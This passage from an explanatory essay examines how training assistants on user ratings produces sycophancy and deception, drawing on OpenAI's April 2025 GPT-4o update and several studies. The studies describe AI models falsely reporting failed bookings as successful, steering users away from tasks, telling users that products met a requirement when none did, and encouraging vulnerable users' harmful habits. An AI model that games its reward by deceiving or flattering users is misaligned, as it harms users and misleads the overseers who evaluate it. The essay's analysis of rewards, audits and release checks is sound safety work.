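In the booking setting, filtering made one problem worse. The judge was shown the tool's error and told that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Suppose the ratings are 5 for a false report, 4 for steering the user away and 2 for an honest admission (invented numbers). If the judge removes every false report but misses the steering, which is harder to detect, steering becomes the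 highest-scoring behaviour left in the data.

In the therapy and political settings, filtering failed in a different way. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. Each round reinforced the most encouraging replies that the judge accepted, which moved the model towards replies the judge would have rejected.

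Reading the model's reasoning was not a dependable check either. Williams and colleagues had one trained model write out its reasoning privately before replying to users with harmful habits. The model almost always justified encouraging the habits by appealing to the users' well-being. The researchers caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### What simulated users leave open

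Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time. In the action-advice setting, users who did something harmful always had a good experience and so gave higher ratings afterwards. They wanted to show that manipulation can arise from this kind of training, and they don't estimate how often it would in practice. They did not train on real users because it would have been costly and, in some of these settings, possibly unethical.

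Another reason for caution about the simulated users is that in three of the four settings, the assistant and its user started as the same model, so a reply that pleased the simulated user may not please a person. The booking result depends least on the simulation because it requires only that users can't see the error and dislike hearing about it.

Williams and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from human subjects in another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues. It found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid evaluators about factual and coding questions. Deceiving a paid evaluator should be harder than deceiving a user, because the model usually knows nothing about the evaluator and can't adapt its tactics to them.

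### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT also became more flattering after OpenAI added user ratings to its reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

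A simple calculation shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.4 lower in users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 25%, the frank reply still wins, because 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If better memory then lets the model tailor its flattery, and the gap in users' ratings grows to 0.7, the flattering reply wins by 0.175 to 0.15. Neither adding users' ratings to the reward nor improving the model's memory would have changed the winner on its own.

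#### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results before the release, but none of the checks it used to decide whether to deploy an update tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

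OpenAI's A/B tests shared a weakness with the new reward. They measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and patterns of use, and a model that has learned to please users should do well on all of these. The tests could have revealed the problem only by measuring something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the advice was sound.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

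These commitments mostly concern testing and release decisions. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' ratings, and wrote that they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the update, also listed among its steps refining training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

#### How much the ratings explain

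OpenAI's account makes it plausible that the new reward contributed, but doesn't establish how much. It includes no comparison between versions trained with and without the ratings. Ratings were also not new to OpenAI's training. In its first post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, and blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

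Some warning signs came before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November, describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April reward can't explain these earlier conversations, so the update probably strengthened an existing tendency.

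The investigation also suggests that OpenAI cared about more than ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the share of users who returned each day or week had become a key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The investigation found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but that OpenAI overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

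This fits with OpenAI's statement that it looks at patterns of use in A/B tests, though OpenAI describes the internal warnings more mildly. A measure such as return rate can also influence a model without being part of the training reward, if the developer favours versions that raise it when choosing which one to release. If a company tests eight versions and releases the one with the highest return rate, it has selected for whatever made people come back, including any flattery.

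### How people rate flattering conversations

These explanations assume that users give higher ratings to conversations that flatter or mislead them, which studies of real people can test. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or with its data, and an AI model classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

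The team looked for three kinds of risk, which they call *disempowerment potential*. A conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, an assistant might agree that strangers are persecuting the user, call the user's partner toxic, or write a breakup message for the user to send word for word. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, even the most common kind occurred in severe form in fewer than one in a thousand. Beliefs were most often distorted by flattering validation, and rarely by outright invention.

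Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true across subjects, so it didn't happen just because people give higher ratings when discussing certain subjects, such as relationships. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which reply users liked.

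In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed the missing comparison with experiments. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The team then randomly assigned 2,405 people in three experiments to sycophantic or disapproving replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute described in writing and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the results of this live experiment on seven-point scales.

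| Measure | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |

Participants therefore preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. Across all three experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it could still influence training. If the two kinds of reply were equally common and the developer subtracted the average rating from each rating, sycophantic replies would receive an average reward of about +0.23 and disapproving ones about −0.23, so repeated updates would favour flattery.

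The experiments don't establish that people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have rated it lower because it was harsh. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The participants lived in the United States and discussed personal disputes, so the size of the effect may differ in other countries and for tasks such as booking a flight.

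A reward model trained on broader standards may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so training with this reward model wouldn't have encouraged the behaviour or removed it.

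### When users catch the cheating

Cursor's developers claim that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work. These findings suggest that this holds only if users notice the cheating in time and their reaction lowers the reward by more than the cheating raised it. A developer can sometimes help users notice sooner. If the airline emails the new itinerary directly to the user, and the app waits ten minutes before asking for a rating, many users will notice a wrong date before they rate. For mistakes that emerge only later, the developer would need hindsight feedback, which users give after seeing the consequences. Neither remedy helps much with steering, because a user whom the assistant has talked out of a trip doesn't expect an itinerary and may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

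In the Claude ratings, conversations had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average when they contained signs that a user had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values. These users often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". But the share was higher than average when users had adopted false beliefs with the assistant's encouragement. In a separate set of about 50 such cases, most users still held the belief and expressed no regret, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships. People can't report a deception they don't know about. They can also fail to notice flattery, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

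Even when most users catch cheating, the rest may not benefit. Just as the therapy model treated its vulnerable users differently, a coding assistant could learn to work carefully on projects with automatic tests, where programmers soon find mistakes, and carelessly on projects without them. Complaints from programmers who test their code would then improve only the work those programmers receive, while the others would keep approving faulty code.

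## Later judgements and combined rewards

The user in session B gave a 5 because she didn't yet know that her ticket was for the wrong day. If the app had asked her three days later, she would have given a much lower rating. To correct misleading rewards, a developer can change when the app asks for ratings, track whether users return, combine several measures, or replace some users with simulated ones. Each remedy helps with some failures but not others.

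### Asking after the consequences

A rating at the end of a session is partly a prediction. Someone who rates a chatbot's shopping advice before the television arrives is guessing how well it will suit them, and the chatbot's description has influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings favours descriptions that raise expectations, even if the descriptions are false. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, collects hindsight feedback without waiting for the real outcome.

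They tested it on chatbots that give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, and customers have to ask it about the features. A typical customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of the three or none. The researchers knew both the requirement and the table, so they could measure how well each customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores

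cheapest suitable price / price paid

so a customer who pays $1,500 when another suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.67.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, played the customers and picked the better of two conversations. It judged them as soon as the customer had decided in one version of the training, and after receiving information on whether the product met the requirement in the other. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1.

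| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Measured utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left its very satisfied customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing, which would have scored 0. Only unsuitable purchases score below 0, and they score −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the version trained with hindsight told the customer the truth. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction while lowering utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

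The team then tested two versions of a similar chatbot with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
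| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Measured utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared the two chatbots by their first ratings would have found no meaningful difference. The participants were shopping because the researchers required it, rather than to meet their own needs, so the figures may not apply to real purchases.

#### When a simulated outcome is enough

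During training, a *world model*, here a language model that predicts what happens next, simulated how each purchase turned out, so there was no need to wait for a television to arrive. The world model can make mistakes and still be useful, provided that its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot's claims can then change what the customer buys but not the predicted outcome of that purchase, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This is why using the chatbot's own small model as the world model worked nearly as well as using the large one, although its simulations were less accurate.

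The chatbot still influences which purchase the world model assesses, so it can learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. If the flight assistant's world model underestimates how often passengers miss 35-minute connections, training will favour short connections. The world model's inputs must also include facts that the assistant can't alter. In session D they would have to include the booking record, because a simulation based only on the conversation would put the user on a Tuesday flight for which she has no ticket. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

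Hindsight ratings also do little to prevent steering. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they wouldn't have noticed if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

#### What waiting costs

Asking real users later avoids the world model's errors. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on what the developer still misses. Suppose each step into the future counts for less by a factor γ. After N steps of hindsight, the measured difference between two policies is wrong by at most

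γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If a step is a day, γ is 0.9 and the daily reward lies between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no waiting, 4.3 after a week and 0.4 after a month. A flight has a natural end point, so its developer could ask the day after the trip.

Fewer users will rate a session if they are asked after the trip. Suppose 3% would rate it immediately and 1% would reply to a message after the trip. The developer then gets 10 ratings per 1,000 sessions instead of 30, and the model being rated may be weeks out of date. A late rating is also harder to interpret, because a traveller who gives a 2 may be complaining about the assistant's choice of flight, a delay or a lost suitcase.

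Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's users to give feedback later and less often as it takes on longer tasks in the background. Each response should be clearer, though, because users will be judging a complete result instead of a single edit.

### Whether users come back

Return visits also reflect what users learn after a session, and the developer can measure them without asking users anything. But people return or stay away for different reasons. The user in session B comes back after two days to complain. Someone with a good booking may not return for six months because they have nowhere to fly, while someone else opens a chatbot every evening out of habit. Customer-service companies often treat a repeat contact within a few days as a sign of failure, while a company that tracks daily use of a consumer product would count the same visit as a success.

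Microsoft found a similar problem with its search engine, Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were less relevant. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. A model trained to raise queries and revenue would have learned to make the results worse.

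Kohavi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by splitting the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone goes from 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each to 8 sessions with 3 queries each. Total queries rise from 20 to 24, even though the person comes back less often and works harder each time. Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising sessions per user, since satisfied users come more often. They would reduce queries per session only "subject to the task being successfully completed", because queries also fall when people give up.

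Sessions per user is a better measure than queries, but it is noisy. Running an experiment longer makes most measures more precise, but it hardly shrinks the margin of error for sessions per user, because the differences between users grow as the experiment goes on. The developer needs more users instead. Effects can also persist after their cause is gone. One Bing experiment's effect on sessions per user took about three weeks to fade after the experiment ended, and users' visits still hadn't fully recovered three months after a serious bug. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, three weeks is about 100 versions, and today's return visits could reflect any of them.

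OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) appeared three months after the company withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

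OpenAI's aim of having users finish what they came for is close to task completion, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures this. Return visits are easier to count, but the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on this measure in tests, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times. The investigation also describes research by OpenAI and MIT, including a month-long study of 981 people in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more, but a reward for daily use would still give the heaviest users' conversations the most weight. In October 2025, an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

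A developer can learn more from a return visit by looking at why the user came back. The flight assistant's developer could count a return as a success only if the earlier booking was correct and the new request is for a different trip.

### Weighted sums and floors

Since every measure leaves something out, developers usually combine several in a weighted sum, as Meta did with helpfulness, safety and hearts. For the flight assistant, the sum could be

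R = b · z + a · rating − c · t

Here z is 1 if the booking record matches the request, or if a search confirms that no suitable flight exists, and 0 otherwise. The time t is in minutes, and the developer chooses the weights b, a and c. Session A scores b + 4a − 12c, and session B scores 5a − 3c. The wrong booking in B therefore beats the right one in A whenever

a + 9c > b

because B has a rating one point higher and takes nine minutes less. The table applies three sets of weights, along with a floor that the text below explains.

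| Session | b = 20, a = 1, c = 1 | b = 20, a = 3, c = 2 | b = 20, a = 12, c = 1 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right flight | 12 | 8 | 56 | 88 |
| B: wrong day | 2 | 9 | 57 | −100 |
| C: no flight, honest report | 17 | 16 | 39 | 95 |
| D: tool failure, false report | 3 | 11 | 58 | −100 |

Weighting either speed or ratings heavily puts B ahead of A. D always beats B because it has the same rating and is a minute faster.

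Raising the weight on completion ranks A first again but doesn't make the assistant honest. Suppose the assistant in session D had admitted that the tool failed, and the user had given it a 2. It would have scored 3a less than it did for the false report, whatever the values of b and c, because the task is incomplete either way. As long as ratings have any weight, this reward favours lying about a failure that the assistant can't avoid.

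A *floor* is a minimum that a session has to meet before anything else counts. The developer could maximise speed subject to verified completion and honest reporting, with these scores:

- A session with a false report scores −100.
- An honest session that leaves the task incomplete scores 0.
- An honest session that completes the task scores 100 minus the number of minutes, with a limit of 60 minutes.

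Sessions B and D now score lowest because the booking record contradicts what the assistant told the user. Honest failures need to score above false reports, because if every session below the floor scored the same, the assistant would have no reason to admit that the tool had failed. Session C scores higher than A because it was quicker, but the assistant can't use this to avoid work, because if a suitable flight existed, the search would find it and the report that there was none would be false.

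The floor also makes the assistant more careful. Re-reading a booking takes half a minute and corrects a mistake in 2% of cases. With a bonus of 20 points and a penalty of 1 per minute, this check lowered the average score. Under the floor, correcting a wrong booking raises the score from −100 to about 90, so the check adds an average of 3.8 points and subtracts only 0.5 for the time it takes.

A weighted sum can act as a floor if the weight on task completion, b, is large enough. When ratings run from 1 to 5 and sessions last up to 60 minutes, the rating and time terms together can differ by at most 4a + 60c, where a and c are the weights on rating and time. A completed task then always scores higher than an incomplete one if b is more than 4a + 60c, which is 64 when a and c are both 1. The developer has to repeat this calculation whenever they add a measure.

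Kohavi and colleagues recommend a similar structure for Bing, which should raise revenue only if doing so doesn't reduce measures such as sessions per user. Han and colleagues also propose a floor, rewarding hearts only for helpful replies, but the proposal is untested.

A floor depends heavily on its tests. If a two-minute false report passes the honesty test with probability q, it earns 98q − 100(1 − q) on average. This is more than the 0 for an honest failure when q is above about 51%. A floor can also be too high for a weak model to learn from, because all its honest attempts may score 0. Training the model to imitate operators first would help.

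### Measures kept out of training

A developer also needs to check whether the reward has improved the assistant, and a measure used in training is unreliable for this. Suppose a measure's score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both vary equally across versions of a model. A version that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in quality. The other point is error, which may come from luck or from something the model has learned to exploit. A separate measure with its own independent error would, on average, show the real gain of 1 point. If the developer adds that measure to the reward, the model will start learning to exploit its errors too.

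A measure kept out of training is a poor check on the reward if the two have similar errors. For example, flattery can raise both ratings and return visits, so neither is a good check on the other. An expert who reads the tool's logs is a better check on both.

#### Random audits

In an audit, an expert compares the assistant's messages with the logs and the booking record. The developer should choose some sessions at random, because an audit of complaints would never include session D. If the assistant lies in 1% of sessions, the expert has to read 299 random sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one lie (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹). A targeted audit can require much less reading. If the tool fails in 2% of sessions and the assistant lies in half of those, reading five sessions with a tool failure gives a 97% chance of finding a lie (1 − 0.5⁵). However, a targeted audit can reveal only the kind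 of problem the developer already suspected.

The developer can use auditors' findings to repair the reward. If the auditors' scores become part of the reward, the developer needs a different check.

#### A/B tests

A/B tests show how real users respond, and developers are often wrong about this. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

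Records of user behavior can be inaccurate. In one test, Microsoft added code that slightly slowed a page, and recorded clicks rose even though users weren't clicking more. The delay gave browsers more time to report each click before moving to the next page. A model rewarded for recorded clicks could have received more reward by being slower.

Early results are also unreliable. In a 21-day test of a change that has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the final margin of error. A company that releases a new model every few hours can't wait for slower effects to appear each time.

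#### Release gates

A *release gate* is a check that can stop a new version from reaching users. Cursor has one in its five-hour cycle. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could block a release over some safety tests, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch, so a model with those problems could still be released.

The gate should also compare new versions with a fixed older one. If each release makes the model 0.1% worse, comparing it only with the previous version would miss the change, but a model updated every five hours would be 13% worse after 30 days (0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.87). When OpenAI withdrew the April update to GPT-4o, it went back to the version from late March. According to the New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, which included the March version,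 as too sycophantic.

A gate becomes less reliable with use, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with a version that passes because of the gate's errors.

### Simulated users

Simulated users respond immediately and lose nothing when an assistant makes a mistake. Many simulators produce only the user's next message, so developers need a separate judge model to score the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators that also score the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply, including a short thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The evaluation can capture dissatisfaction that a user doesn't express, as when someone rephrases a request without complaining.

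The team trained simulators with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The users hadn't recorded their thoughts, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred their hidden evaluations from the conversations. The researchers then tested the simulators on 909 other conversations, about maths tutoring and writing documents, which the participants had rated. The simulators' ratings had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with the participants' ratings. Models of the same sizes that were only instructed to act as users reached 0.24 to 0.34. The largest trained simulator did no better than the smallest.

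Naous and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter simulator to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. They compared several combinations of simulator and reward by measuring the share of requirements the assistant met on real user requests in WildBench.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | None | 28.8% |
| Model with instructions only | Separate judge | 39.8% |
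| Model with instructions only | Simulator | 40.5% |
| Trained to write messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | Simulator | 41.4% |

Reinforcement learning with any of these simulators produced most of the improvement. The best combination beat the worst by less than 2 points, and the reported margins account for variation between repeated answers from each trained model but not between repeated training runs. The clearer benefit of taking the reward from the new simulator was that it used 55% less computation than adding a judge.

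Both models were very small by current standards, and a simulator of that size may not detect the mistakes of a much more capable assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hidden evaluations and also judged the final test, so an assistant could have scored higher because Gemini made the same errors in both. A test with real users would be a more independent check.

A correlation of about 0.4 leaves plenty of room for training to exploit the simulator. If the relationship were linear, a reply that raised the simulated rating by one standard deviation would raise a real user's rating by only 0.4 standard deviations on average. Further training could produce replies that the simulator rates highly but real users do not. The simulators with hidden evaluations were also less likely to complain than those trained only to write messages, which could leave more of an assistant's faults unpenalized. The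 developer can check for these problems by having real users rate a sample of the trained assistant's sessions and keeping those ratings out of training.

Even a perfect simulator would not solve the problem in session D. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only what a user could observe. This makes the simulation realistic, but it means a simulated user would also give the false report a 5. The developer could correct this by borrowing from Liang and colleagues and showing the simulated user the booking record before asking for a rating.

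### Consent to live training

Training on real users avoids the simulator's errors but makes those users part of an experiment. Jackson and colleagues present real users as an advantage of Cursor's method, but their account doesn't discuss consent. Agreeing to let the developer train on records of one's sessions is separate from agreeing to receive a version whose behaviour the developer is still testing. Someone booking a flight might accept the first and refuse the second.

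How much this matters depends on what a mistake does to the user. An unwanted code suggestion wastes a moment, but a flight-booking assistant that learns from its failures on live users has to book some of them the wrong ticket. Liang and colleagues cite the ethical difficulty of exposing people to real consequences as a reason to simulate outcomes. The developer could also ask for volunteers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to do this in some cases through an opt-in test phase. But volunteers may be more enthusiastic or experienced than other users, so a model that learns from them may serve everyone else less well. Other people affected by the assistant, such as a colleague who has to review its code, also haven't volunteered.

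One compromise is to limit live experiments to choices that users can easily reverse, such as the order in which the assistant lists flights. The developer can then use simulations to train the assistant on actions that spend money or delete files, and require the user's approval before it takes those actions for real.
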